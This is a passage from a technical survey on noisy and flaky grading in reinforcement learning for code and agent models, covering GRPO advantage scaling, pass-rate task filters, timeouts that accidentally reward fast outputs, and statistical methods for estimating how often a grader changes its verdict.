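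Dividing by the standard deviation gives more influence to groups that are mixed only because of one grading error. After the division, the squared advantages in any mixed group add up to the group size, *G*. By that measure, such a group of eight counts as much as one with four real successes and four real failures. If the method only subtracted the mean, the sums would be 0.875 and 2, so the evenly split group would count more than twice as much. Leaving out the division made little difference in Hou's experiments, but those runs used an accurate grader.

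Zhou and colleagues repeated their comparison with GRPO in place of rejection sampling and counted how often grading errors turned a uniform group into a mixed one. With an accurate grader, 48.8% of groups had identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them. That share fell to 36.7% when the grader passed a quarter of incorrect outputs, and to 14.1% when it failed a quarter of correct ones. The extra updates were harmful in the second case, where 60.8% of the policy's training rollouts were truly correct, compared with 69.6% under the accurate grader.

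False fails did almost no harm under rejection sampling, but under GRPO they damaged the training signal more than false passes did, because GRPO discourages a correct output that is marked wrong. This policy also succeeded more often than it failed, so many groups contained only correct outputs, and a false fail in one of these groups made its rewards unequal. On held-out problems, the runs with false fails scored 1.9 points lower than those with false passes, but the confidence interval included zero.

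### Filters that prefer mixed results

GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of rollouts that all receive the same reward, so many teams filter out tasks that produce such groups. *Act Wisely* (2026), which trains a model to use tools on images and text, samples eight rollouts per task and keeps only tasks with both successes and failures. This saves computation, but it can also keep an easy task with an unreliable grader, since grading errors can make its results look like those of a task of medium difficulty.

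Suppose the policy always solves a task and the grader has a flake rate of 10%. All eight rollouts pass with probability 0.9⁸ = 0.43, so the task has mixed results 57% of the time. If the policy has mastered 1,000 tasks, of which 50 have this flake rate, the filter drops all 950 stable tasks and keeps about 28 of the flaky ones because of grading noise alone.

More rollouts make this rule worse, because one verdict that differs from the rest is enough to keep a task. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) runs up to 16 attempts per question and keeps questions with a pass rate between 1/16 and 15/16. A narrower band is much less sensitive to a low flake rate but helps little when the rate is high. The table gives the chance that each rule keeps a task the policy always solves.

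| Flake rate | Any mix in 8 rollouts | Any mix in 16 rollouts | 4 to 12 passes in 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 7% |
| 30% | 94% | over 99% | 75% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | 98% |

The last column shows the rule that *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) uses to decide which tasks to repeat. Each training step takes 32 tasks with 16 rollouts each. Tasks with a pass rate from 0.25 to 0.75 go into a buffer, where they wait at least ten steps before the policy attempts them again. Up to 75% of each later batch comes from the buffer, starting with the tasks whose pass rates are closest to 0.5. A task leaves the buffer after 15 reuses, or earlier if its pass rate moves outside the 0.25 to 0.75 range.

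They reason that the expected size of the update is proportional to the variance of the reward, *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when the pass rate *p* is one half. But this variance includes grading noise as well as real differences between outputs, so a task whose grader passes any output with probability one half gets top priority. Its pass rate stays near one half whatever the policy learns, so it is likely to remain in the band until it reaches the limit on reuse, whereas a task with a sound grader leaves once the policy has learned it.

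Prompt Replay produced faster early gains than ordinary sampling, but then levelled off. In two of the three comparisons, the researchers ran the baseline for longer, and the baseline levelled off about two points higher. They suspect they repeated too few tasks too often. Flaky grading is an unlikely cause because the tasks were mathematics problems with fixed answers. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show how the rule behaves with an unreliable grader. *MMR1* (2025) uses a similar sampler that favours tasks with high expected reward variance and fills the rest of each batch at random.

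Filtering during training can also shift the balance between sources of tasks. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) points out that when a training system discards uniform groups, each environment's real share of the data is proportional to its planned share multiplied by the fraction of its groups that are mixed. Suppose two environments have equal planned shares. In one, the grader is stable and 30% of groups are mixed. In the other, the policy solves every task but the grader has a 10% flake rate, so 57% of groups are mixed. The second environment then supplies about two thirds of the retained groups, even though the policy has nothing left to learn from it. The logs from the paper's own runs did not identify the discarded groups, so the actual shares could not be reconstructed.

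Some teams try to remove noisy tasks by filtering out those with low pass rates. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) flags a task as potentially noisy if a strong model fails it in all 16 attempts. This can catch a wrong answer key, but it will usually miss a solvable task with an intermittent grader, because the model will almost always pass at least once. *QUBRIC* (2026) keeps tasks with pass rates of 20% to 50%, partly because those with very low rates are "disproportionately noisy", which fits the arithmetic of rare successes. When the researchers lowered the band to 10–30%, scores fell on two of three benchmarks, but that band also contained less than half as much data, so noise may not be the reason.

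#### Evidence from prompt optimisation

*GEPA-Curator* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether pass-rate rules mistake flaky tasks for useful ones. It left the model's parameters unchanged and used a language model to read an agent's failures and revise its instructions. It compared two ways of choosing which tasks to learn from. A numerical rule skipped a task for a while after three successes or three failures in a row, so tasks with mixed results stayed in. The alternative was a second language model that read each task's history and looked for signs of inconsistent grading.

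On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps that the researchers regard as cleanly graded, the numerical rule scored 48.6% and the reading model 46.9% on the standard test. The reading model did better on tasks from the code-hosting site GitLab, where a language model judged the results. It scored 84.2%, while the numerical rule scored 81.8%, slightly below the 82.5% from using no selection. Yu and colleagues explain that the judge's flaky verdicts are numerically similar to those on difficult but learnable tasks. These results would be expected if pass-rate rules retain noise, but the differences are small relative to the spread between evaluations, and the researchers also used the GitLab validation tasks to choose the final prompts.

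They also tested how flaky tasks affect the others. The agent reached near-perfect accuracy when they mixed learnable tasks with easy ones, but peaked at 12 out of 16 when they replaced the easy tasks with flaky ones. The flaky group included ambiguous tasks as well as those with an unstable judge, so the result does not isolate the effect of grading noise.

Difficulty estimates are unreliable even with a perfectly repeatable grader. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeatedly labelled mathematics problems as hard if the model solved them in at most 10% of attempts. They estimate that with eight rollouts per problem, two such labellings would agree on only 63% of the problems that either marked as hard. Reaching 90% would take about 242 rollouts per problem. But an unstable filter need not ruin training. The researchers trained models with two versions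 of the filter, which removed 5% and 28% of the usable training signal, and the models' accuracies differed by less than one point. The experiment was too small to rule out a real difference of that size.

### Choosing the best from a small sample

Picking the highest of several noisy estimates is another way of selecting for luck. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz analysed this in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (1993). They studied Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action and updates the value of a situation from the highest estimate among the actions that follow. Errors that are zero on average do not stay zero after this step, because the maximum tends to pick an action whose estimate is too high. If *n* actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −ε and +ε, the highest estimate is too high by

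ε(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1)

on average. With eight actions and errors of up to 0.1, the excess is 0.078. Q-learning then uses the inflated value to update earlier situations, so the error spreads. This is called maximization bias.

Hado van Hasselt proposed a remedy in *Double Q-learning* (2010). The method keeps two sets of estimates based on separate experience, and uses one to choose the action and the other to value it. The luck that made an action look best in the first set does not carry over to the second. However, the method can underestimate the best available value, because the action it chooses may not be the best one.

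GRPO has no table of action values and takes no maximum, so this bias does not enter its update. But a training team faces the same problem when it picks the best-scoring patch, checkpoint or prompt. James Smith and Robert Winkler described the general case in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than its estimate. If eight patches each pass half the time and each is graded four times, the highest observed pass rate will average about 84%, but the patch that earned it will still pass half the time in fresh gradings.

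Smith and Winkler recommend pulling each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and more strongly when the estimate is noisy. A team can also measure the winner again on fresh data. Yu and colleagues did this in their main experiments, choosing each final prompt on validation tasks and reporting its score on separate test tasks.

Small samples can also turn a learner against noisy options. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold ones too. After a bad experience with an option, a learner tries it less often and so collects less of the evidence that would correct a wrong impression. A lucky early result is easier to correct because the learner keeps trying the option.

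Suppose one approach always earns a reward of 0.7, a second earns 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, and a third always earns 0.6. A learner that drops an approach as soon as its average falls below 0.6 never drops the first. It drops the second after one attempt 30% of the time, even though both average 0.7. The effect is weaker in policy-gradient training, because a discouraged output becomes less likely but rarely disappears at once.

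A rule that permanently retires tasks after early failures is more vulnerable to noisy rewards. Chakma and colleagues examined 218 problems that an earlier research method would have excluded for earning no reward in training. In a later evaluation with 128 attempts per problem, the model solved 116 of them at least once. A grader that wrongly failed a rare success would also cause a solvable problem to be excluded, though the grader was not at fault here.

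### Outputs that work only some of the time

So far the noise has come from the grader, but an output can also behave randomly. A program has a race condition if its result depends on which of two operations finishes first. A patch with such a bug might work nine times in ten, so even a perfectly accurate test would pass it nine times in ten. The Teleport crash may have been such a case, since the researchers never found its cause.

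If each patch is graded once, a patch that works 90% of the time earns an average reward of 0.9, compared with 1 for a sound patch, so the reward only slightly favours fixing the bug. In a group with four patches of each kind, all eight pass 66% of the time, and the update then treats them all the same. If a team starts with equal numbers of the two kinds and keeps only passing outputs, 47% of what it keeps still has the bug.

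Whether that is a fault in the reward depends on the task's goal. If the goal is to maximise the average number of successful runs, a patch that works nine times in ten should get nine tenths of the credit. If the goal is to repair a server that must not crash, the patch is incorrect, and the grader has a 90% chance of wrongly passing it.

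## How noisy rewards favour fast and lightweight outputs

A correct, deterministic program can still fail at random if it runs close to a time or memory limit. It passes when the machine is idle but fails when other jobs slow the machine down. A quick program passes either way, so it earns a higher expected reward even if nobody asked for speed. The scaling by *J* assumes that every correct output has the same chance of a false fail, which is not true here.

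### How the chance of passing depends on runtime

Suppose a grader stops any program after 10 seconds. Load on the machine multiplies each runtime by a random slowdown factor with a median of 1, and the logarithm of the factor is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. About two thirds of the factors then lie between 0.74 and 1.35. A correct program that typically takes *t* seconds passes with probability

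*q*(*t*) = Φ(ln(10/*t*) / 0.3)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. A program that takes 2 seconds fails only if the slowdown exceeds 5, which practically never happens. One that takes 8 seconds fails if the slowdown exceeds 1.25, so it passes only 77% of the time.

These probabilities change with the load. The table adds a quiet cluster, where the median slowdown is 0.8, and a busy one, where it is 1.25.

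| Typical runtime | Quiet cluster | Normal load | Busy cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 seconds | over 99% | 99% | 94% |
| 8 seconds | 93% | 77% | 50% |

Suppose a GRPO group has eight correct solutions, four that take 2 seconds and four that take 8. An accurate grader would pass them all, so the task would not affect the update. Under normal load, at least one slow solution times out in 65% of groups. Averaged over all groups, the fast solutions have an advantage of +0.30 and the slow ones −0.30. In a group with four real successes and four real failures, the advantages are +1 and −1, so the accidental pressure towards speed is about 30% as strong as the intended pressure towards correctness.

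Rewards still favour fast solutions if one slowdown affects all eight gradings, as might happen on a single machine. All four slow solutions then time out in 23% of groups, and the average advantage is +0.23 for fast solutions and −0.23 for slow ones. Plesner and colleagues found that errors shared across a group did little harm, but their errors reversed every grade in the group, whereas a shared slowdown fails only the slow solutions.

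The number of tests matters too. A program that takes 6 seconds on a test passes it 96% of the time. If it has to pass ten such tests, each with an independent slowdown, it succeeds only 64% of the time.

### Anthropic's experiment with resource limits

Memory limits can have a similar effect on agents. In February 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks for agents. Each task has a recommended processor capacity and amount of memory. Anthropic's scores did not match the public leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's cluster guaranteed each container the recommended resources but killed it as soon as it used more. The leaderboard's provider let containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

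Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no cap. The Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks stayed the same. Infrastructure errors fell at every step, from 5.8% at 1x to 2.1% at 3x and 0.5% without a cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without a cap than at 1x (*p* < 0.01).

The effect of extra resources changed at about 3x. Between 1x and 3x, errors fell by almost two thirds, but the success rate changed no more than it would by chance, because most of the attempts that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway. Between 3x and no cap, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4 points. The extra resources let the agent use approaches that need a lot of them, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive test suites.

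In the task bn-fit-modify, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a model of how variables depend on one another. Some agents start by installing the usual Python data science packages. This works when the memory limit is generous, but when it is tight, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other agents write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

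Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. It varied the memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and the score was 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline memory than at the baseline.

Anthropic measured evaluation scores and did not train a model on the results. The experiment shows that a heavy approach can fail under limits where a light one works. A policy trained on those rewards should therefore move towards the light approach, but the experiment did not measure how far or how fast. The 5.8% error rate is also higher than the rate of false fails, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway.

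The failure on bn-fit-modify is closer to a systematic error than to run-to-run variance, because a memory cap far below what the installation needs will stop it every time. The outcome becomes random when the installation needs close to the capped amount, or when the available memory depends on what else the machine is running.

#### How much margin a limit needs

Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed resources and the kill threshold separately, far enough apart to absorb brief spikes but close enough that scores at the two levels do not differ measurably. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill threshold of three times the recommended amount met that standard.

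Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited the same benchmark and found that some task contributors had based resource budgets on their own usage and set them too tight. The researchers raised these budgets, generally to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests needed. With the slowdown in the worked example, a time margin of 1.5 would still make the reference solution time out in 9% of runs, and a correct solution that takes 25% longer would time out in 27%.

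*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) used a wider margin, setting each problem's time limit at three times the reference solution's runtime, with a minimum of 10 seconds and a maximum of 30. The limit is therefore more than ten times the runtime of a reference solution that finishes in under a second, but only 1.2 times the runtime of one that takes 25 seconds.

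Some programs that time out would still fail with a longer limit. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) re-ran timed-out solutions to programming problems with 100 times the original time limit, and between 5% and 14% of them ran out of memory, a problem the original timeout had hidden.

### Evidence from training

The closest training evidence comes from an experiment that deliberately varied time limits. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on about 1,000 competitive-programming problems. They then tested its solutions to 302 other problems for correctness and ranked their speed against correct human solutions. The table shows the results after 10,000 updates with each of three per-test time limits.

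| Time limit in training | Correct | Correct and in the fastest 50% | Correct and in the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| 2 seconds | 46.6% | 22.1% | 10.6% |
| 0.5 seconds | 47.3% | 29.4% | 17.5% |

Training with the shortest time limit made the model's programs faster without lowering correctness. The speed gains were much larger than the researchers' estimated margin of about 1.4 points for a single training run. Stricter limits, set for each test from the runtimes of human solutions, lowered correctness by roughly 17–27% relative to comparable runs.

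A policy can therefore learn to produce faster programs from a pass-or-fail time limit alone. The researchers set these limits deliberately and ran the programs on a controlled service, so the experiment did not test random timeouts. But random slowdowns also make the expected reward fall as runtime rises, and the policy update does not depend on whether anyone intended that.

The strength of the effect depends on how many correct outputs run close to the time limit. The original tests for these programming problems took 0.088 seconds on average, so a moderate slowdown would almost never push a correct solution past 10 seconds. Ding and colleagues found that software repair tasks can also be insensitive to cuts in processor capacity.

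#### Sandboxes under load

When the grader runs on the training machines, training can create load that disrupts grading. Chambon and colleagues compared a remote service, which ran each program on isolated processors, with a local sandbox on the training machines. They repeated 724 timing jobs in the local sandbox while adding artificial processor load. Without added load, 294 jobs did not complete. The number rose to 485 when the added load equalled half the machine's capacity, 531 at full capacity and 613 at twice the capacity. Slow runs, crashes and memory failures all contributed. The researchers did not break the failures down by each program's normal running time, so the results do not show how much more often load causes slow programs to fail.

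The remote service also had occasional bad periods. In the worst one, which lasted fewer than 100 of 10,000 updates, the timeout rate peaked at 14.1% and the average reward fell to 0.02, compared with 0.34 over the whole run. Some of those timeouts probably came from the researchers' fallback rule. When the service returned no usable result, they re-ran the test locally. If a test that measured speed passed locally, they recorded a timeout because they did not trust the local timing.

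*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem in training a coding agent. Large container images had filled the sandbox machines' disks to about 95%, and constant clean-up slowed the sandboxes until timeouts invalidated 6–7% of rollouts. Removing unneeded images earlier brought that rate below 1%. Training collapses also became about ten times rarer, but this cannot be credited to fewer timeouts alone, because the team had also fixed other faults, including one that corrupted the grader's results on another 6–7% of samples.

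Samples still need a reward when sandbox failures persist after retries. *Code-A1* (2026) retried failed executions up to five times and gave zero reward to samples that remained unresponsive. It argues that this leaves the update unaffected because the samples in a group then have identical rewards. That is true if the fault affects the whole group. If it affects only some samples and others pass, the update discourages the affected samples regardless of their quality.

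### Long rollouts and cut-off attempts

The longer an agent's rollout lasts, the more likely a fault is to interrupt it. If the risk is constant over time and a one-hour rollout has a 5% chance of being interrupted, a ten-minute rollout has a 0.9% chance. When the system scores interruptions as failures, the shorter rollout gets a higher average reward for the same quality of work. The agent could shorten its rollouts by finding a more direct solution, but also by skipping its own tests.

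*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) accounts for this difference in exposure in its evaluations. It points out that a struggling agent tends to run longer, so replacing only the interrupted attempts would replace more of the difficult ones and inflate the score. When a fault prevented a block of tasks from finishing, the researchers discarded and reran the whole block.

Some training teams mask rollouts that reach a time, context or turn limit, leaving them out of the update. According to *SWE-Master* (2026), the earlier project DeepSWE found that this made training more stable, but in SWE-Master's own experiments it caused the reward to decline until training collapsed. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a plausible reason for such failures. Its longest rollouts often came from agents stuck in a loop, and discarding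 them meant the policy was never penalised for looping.

These masking rules group together two kinds of event. An agent that loops until it runs out of turns has failed through its own behaviour, which the update should discourage, whereas an agent that loses its container because another job filled the disk is not at fault. A training system can record the second kind as no verdict, although *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) reports no exact way to tell the two kinds apart when the agent runs arbitrary code inside the environment.

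Masking also removes only part of the preference for speed. In the worked example, the update would no longer discourage the 23% of slow solutions that time out. But in a group that also contains real failures, it would still reinforce every fast solution and only 77% of the slow ones.

### Accidental and intended speed rewards

Although faster programs are usually better, the extra pressure towards speed from random timeouts can make training favour the worse of two approaches. Suppose one approach to a task is always correct and takes 8 seconds, while another takes 2 seconds and is correct 85% of the time. Under normal load, timeouts reduce the first approach's average reward to 0.77, while the second earns 0.85, so training favours the less accurate approach. On a quiet cluster, the first earns 0.93 and training favours it instead, even though the task is the same.

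The accidental reward is also a poor measure of speed. Under normal load, cutting a program's runtime from 8 seconds to 5 raises its expected reward by 22 points, but cutting it from 5 seconds to 2 adds only 1 point. The load also depends partly on the policy. Chambon and colleagues observed that their stronger model wrote more correct programs, which ran through more of the speed tests and put more load on the execution service. As a policy improves, its slow solutions may therefore time out more often.

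A reward designed to favour speed measures runtime under controlled conditions and specifies how speed trades off against correctness. Chambon and colleagues generated larger test inputs so that runtime differences would stand out from the noise, and ranked each program against human solutions to the same problem. Their best reward counted a program as a success only if it was correct and ranked in the fastest 30%. The 7B model trained with this reward produced correct solutions 46.2% of the time, almost the same as the 46.9% from training for correctness on the same tests. Of its solutions, 31.3% were both correct and in the faster half.

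That reward also treats slow, correct programs as failures, which shows that doing so is not always harmful. But here the researchers chose the threshold and held the measuring conditions nearly constant. Other ways of rewarding speed did much worse. When they gave separate credit for speed, fast but incorrect programs could earn some of the reward, and correctness fell to 35.8%. When they rewarded speed alone, the model stopped producing correct programs.

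### Timing noise when speed is the reward

Even when speed is the goal, a single timing may be too noisy to use as a reward. Chambon and colleagues repeatedly timed unchanged programs in the local sandbox and ranked them against human solutions. On average, a program's best and worst rankings differed by 41 percentile points, enough to move it from the fastest 30% to the slowest 30%. The standard deviation was 11 points locally and about 2 on the remote service.

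Short runs are especially hard to compare. A delay of 50 milliseconds hardly matters for a program that takes 5 seconds, but it more than doubles the measured time of one that takes 40 milliseconds. *Autotuning GPU Thread Block Sizes for Large-Scale Stencil Applications* (2026) found that the shortest GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors, could show large relative variation because fixed overhead, such as launching the kernel, made up more of the measured time. A policy that learns to write faster kernels may therefore make its own reward noisier.

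*KernelBrain* (2026), which describes a system that searches for faster kernels, reports that the 99th percentile of repeated timings was 1% to 25% above the median, depending on the kernel and input size. It warns that this spread can reorder candidates of similar speed. Choosing the fastest candidate then rewards luck, as in the optimizer's curse. If eight equally fast kernels are each timed once with random variation of 5%, the apparent winner will on average look about 7% faster than it is.

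*CUDA-L1* (2025) trains a model to write faster kernels, using the reference kernel's runtime divided by the new kernel's as the reward. The researchers found that timings of identical kernels varied enough to destabilise training, so they gave each evaluation its own graphics processor, timed every candidate repeatedly for 30 minutes and discarded results that varied too much. If a kernel appeared more than three times as fast as the reference, or more than twice as fast as the previous best, they timed it again on another processor of the same type and accepted the result only if the two measurements differed by less than 10%.

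Another procedure, which takes less compute, is to ignore small differences. *OptiML* (2026), another kernel-search system, takes the median of several timings after warm-up runs and rejects any improvement below a minimum size. Chambon and colleagues found a similar benefit in training, where a reward with a single speed threshold produced more fast programs than one that rose continuously with speed. They suspect the continuous reward passed more of the timing noise into the update.

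They also stopped dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, partly to avoid magnifying isolated timing errors. To keep timings comparable, they discarded rollouts more than 30 updates old and did not reuse earlier rewards, because the service's speed might have changed since then.

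## Estimating how often a grader changes its verdict

A training team can measure run-to-run variance by regrading stored outputs and counting how often the verdict changes. This can take a lot of gradings, because many unstable tests fail less than once in a hundred runs. The result also depends on the conditions, so twenty gradings in a row on one otherwise idle machine may all agree even if the grader often fails under the load of a training run.

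### Regrading a single output

The team first saves the exact output, such as a patch, so that nothing the policy does later can affect the result. It then grades the output *n* times, each time in a clean copy of the environment, and counts the passes, *k*. It estimates the pass probability as *q̂* = *k*/*n* and calculates an interval around the estimate to show its uncertainty.

The copies need to be clean because one grading can affect the next. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), which evaluates software tests, resets the codebase between executions so that test data, caches and side effects cannot carry over. In *Understanding Reproducibility and Characteristics of Flaky Tests Through Test Reruns* (2020), Lam, Winter and colleagues ran the test suites of Java projects 4,000 times each, with 100 runs per virtual machine. In one project, three tests created a file to mark each network port they used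 and never deleted these files. Only 152 ports were available, so all three tests passed in the first 50 runs on each machine and failed from the 52nd run onwards. Their measured failure rate was about 50%, but none of them would have failed this way on a fresh machine.

The usual textbook interval, *q̂* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. If an output passes 18 of 20 gradings, it runs from 77% to 103%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

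(*q̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*q̂*(1 − *q̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 18 passes in 20, it gives 70% to 97%. For the Teleport patch, which passed two of three gradings, it gives 21% to 94%.

A Bayesian alternative starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the team believes about *q* before grading. If the prior is Beta(*a*, *b*), the distribution after grading is Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*). The prior Beta(1, 1) treats every value of *q* as equally likely. After 18 passes in 20, it becomes Beta(19, 3), whose central 95% also runs from 70% to 97%.

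Estimating a test's flakiness rate is more useful than labelling the test flaky or stable. According to *Do Test and Environmental Complexity Increase Flakiness?* (2024), most of the system tests that SAP runs on its HANA database before accepting a code change show some flakiness if repeated often enough, so a yes-or-no label depends largely on how many times someone ran the test.

### How many gradings it takes

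Identical verdicts limit how high the flake rate can be, but a few of them say very little. If each grading fails with probability *f*, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on *f*, at 95% confidence, of

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. After 100 passes in a row, the limit is 3%. After three, it is 63%. Since a flake rate cannot exceed 50% by definition, three identical verdicts do not exclude any flake rate at this level of confidence. Even a grader that decides by coin toss agrees with itself three times in a row a quarter of the time.

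The table shows the chance that a set of independent gradings contains both a pass and a fail, which reveals the instability.

| Flake rate | 3 gradings | 10 gradings | 59 gradings | 300 gradings | Gradings needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48% | 89% | over 99% | over 99% | 14 |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 95% | over 99% | 59 |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 45% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 6% | 26% | 2,995 |

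An admission filter that requires three matching verdicts therefore lets through 86% of outputs with a 5% flake rate.

Flake rates well below 5% are common in real software. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* estimated that it takes about 170 runs to be 95% sure that a typical test has no flakiness unrelated to test order. That number of runs corresponds to a flake rate just under 2%.

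The rates were lower still in Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers. In *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025), Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues ran the test suite of Qiskit's core component 10,000 times for each of 23 releases, which took about 70 years of processor time. They found 62 flaky tests among 27,026, with a median failure rate of 0.09%. At that rate, a team would need about 3,300 gradings for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

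Even 10,000 runs may miss some unstable tests. A test that fails once in 10,000 runs could have a true failure rate several times lower than that. Kim and colleagues calculate that if the true rate were at the lower end of the Wilson interval, one would need about 169,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing another failure. They also cite an earlier study of Java projects in which 10 reruns found about 26% of the known flaky tests, 100 found 45% and 1,000 found 67%.

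### From single tests to a whole suite

A failure rate of 0.1% sounds harmless, but a grader that runs many tests usually requires all of them to pass. If a suite has 200 tests and each fails independently 0.1% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 18%

The suite would reject a correct patch in nearly one in five gradings, even though none of its tests would look unstable after ten runs.

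This calculation assumes that the tests fail independently, and often they don't. Lam and colleagues point out that the suite's failure rate can be as low as that of its worst test, if all the failures occur in the same runs, or as high as the sum of the individual rates, if no two tests ever fail together. Of the 14 suites in which they found several flaky tests, three were at the lower limit, six at the upper limit and five in between. In a suite with 32 flaky tests, the worst test failed 5.1% of the time and the individual rates added up to 46%. The suite failed in 30% of runs, compared with about 37% if the failures had been independent.

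*Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) studied how often tests fail together, using 10,000 runs of the test suites of 24 Java projects. Tests were grouped by how much their failing runs overlapped. Of 810 flaky tests, 75% belonged to a cluster, and clusters averaged 13.5 tests. One project had 116 flaky tests, 113 of them in a single cluster. In another project, two tests failed in exactly the same eight runs out of 10,000 because a server refused their connections. Network problems contributed to 25 of the 45 clusters and external dependencies to 14.

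Clustering can greatly change the estimate for the suite. If the 200 tests in the example formed about 15 groups that always failed together, the suite would fail 1.5% of the time instead of 18%. A team should therefore measure the verdict of the whole suite directly. It should also keep the individual test results to find out what went wrong, since a single repair may stabilise many tests.

### Estimating the noise in a whole environment

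Grading every output hundreds of times is too expensive for an environment with thousands of tasks. To learn how noisy the rewards are on average, a team can take a random sample of real rollouts, grade each output twice and count the disagreements. An output with pass probability *q* gets a pass and then a fail with probability *q*(1 − *q*), and the reverse order has the same probability. The expected disagreement rate is therefore

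E[2*q*(1 − *q*)]

which is exactly twice the run-to-run variance, E[*q*(1 − *q*)]. This works even if every output has a different *q*.

Suppose a team regrades 1,000 rollouts and the two verdicts differ for 30 of them. The disagreement rate is 3%, with a Wilson interval of 2.1% to 4.3%, so the run-to-run variance is about 0.015. If 40% of the rollouts pass, the total variance of the reward is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and grading noise accounts for about 6% of it.

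Grading many outputs twice is a better way to estimate how often a grader changes its verdict than grading a few outputs many times. With 2,000 gradings, a team could grade 1,000 outputs twice or 20 outputs 100 times. If 5% of outputs are unstable, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of them.

Data from three gradings can give the same estimate. The chance that three verdicts are not unanimous is 3*q*(1 − *q*), so two thirds of the observed rate of mixed results estimates how often two gradings would disagree. Ding and colleagues found two mixed results among the 1,929 evaluations they selected and repeated, which gives a disagreement rate of about 0.07% for those evaluations, though not for the whole benchmark.

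The uncertainty of the estimate depends on how many separate tasks the sample covers. Ding and colleagues put the upper limit on the share of unstable evaluations at 0.33% if all 1,929 evaluations are independent. But both unstable evaluations came from one task out of 200, and the upper limit on the share of tasks with an unstable evaluation is 2.35%. A team that samples several rollouts per task should treat tasks as the independent units when calculating its confidence interval.

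A stored training reward can serve as the first of two gradings, but only if the conditions have not changed since. Ding and colleagues reran 112 patches that the benchmark had officially rejected, and nine of them passed in every new run. Comparing old and new verdicts would have counted those nine as disagreements, even though their verdicts did not vary across the new runs.

#### Finding out which tasks are unstable

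The average disagreement rate doesn't show where the noise comes from. A rate of 3% could mean that every output has a flake rate of 1.5%, which would suggest a fault in shared infrastructure. It could also mean that 6% of outputs pass half the time and the rest are stable, in which case the team should repair particular tasks.

When an output's gradings disagree, grading it several more times helps tell these cases apart. Kim and colleagues used a similar two-stage approach, first running the full suite multiple times and then rerunning only the suspicious tests. The team should estimate each output's flake rate from the new gradings alone, to avoid the optimizer's curse.

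If the team has graded every task's reference solution a few times, it can pool the results with a beta-binomial model. The model assumes that each task has its own failure rate, drawn from a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution that all the tasks share. The chance of *k* failures in *n* gradings is then

C(*n*, *k*) · B(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*) / B(*a*, *b*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* gradings out of *n* and B is the beta function. The team finds the values of *a* and *b* that make the results across all tasks most probable. The estimated failure rate for one task is then (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

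Suppose the fit gives *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 4.95, for an average failure rate of 1%. The estimated failure rate is then 0.6% for a task with no failures in three gradings and 13% for a task with one, compared with raw rates of 0% and 33%. A Beta(1, 1) prior would give 20% and 40%, because it assumes an average failure rate of 50%.

One beta distribution may not fit all the tasks. The failure rates of 62 flaky tests in Qiskit formed two groups, with 34 tests failing in at most one run in a thousand, 13 failing in more than one run in ten, and only 15 in between. Two gradings per task are enough to fit *a* and *b* but not to check the fit, so the team should grade at least some tasks more than twice.

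### Stopping early

A team that only needs to decide whether a task is stable enough can stop regrading as soon as the evidence is strong. The standard method is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses it to test agents whose behavior varies between runs, and the same calculation works for repeated gradings of one output.

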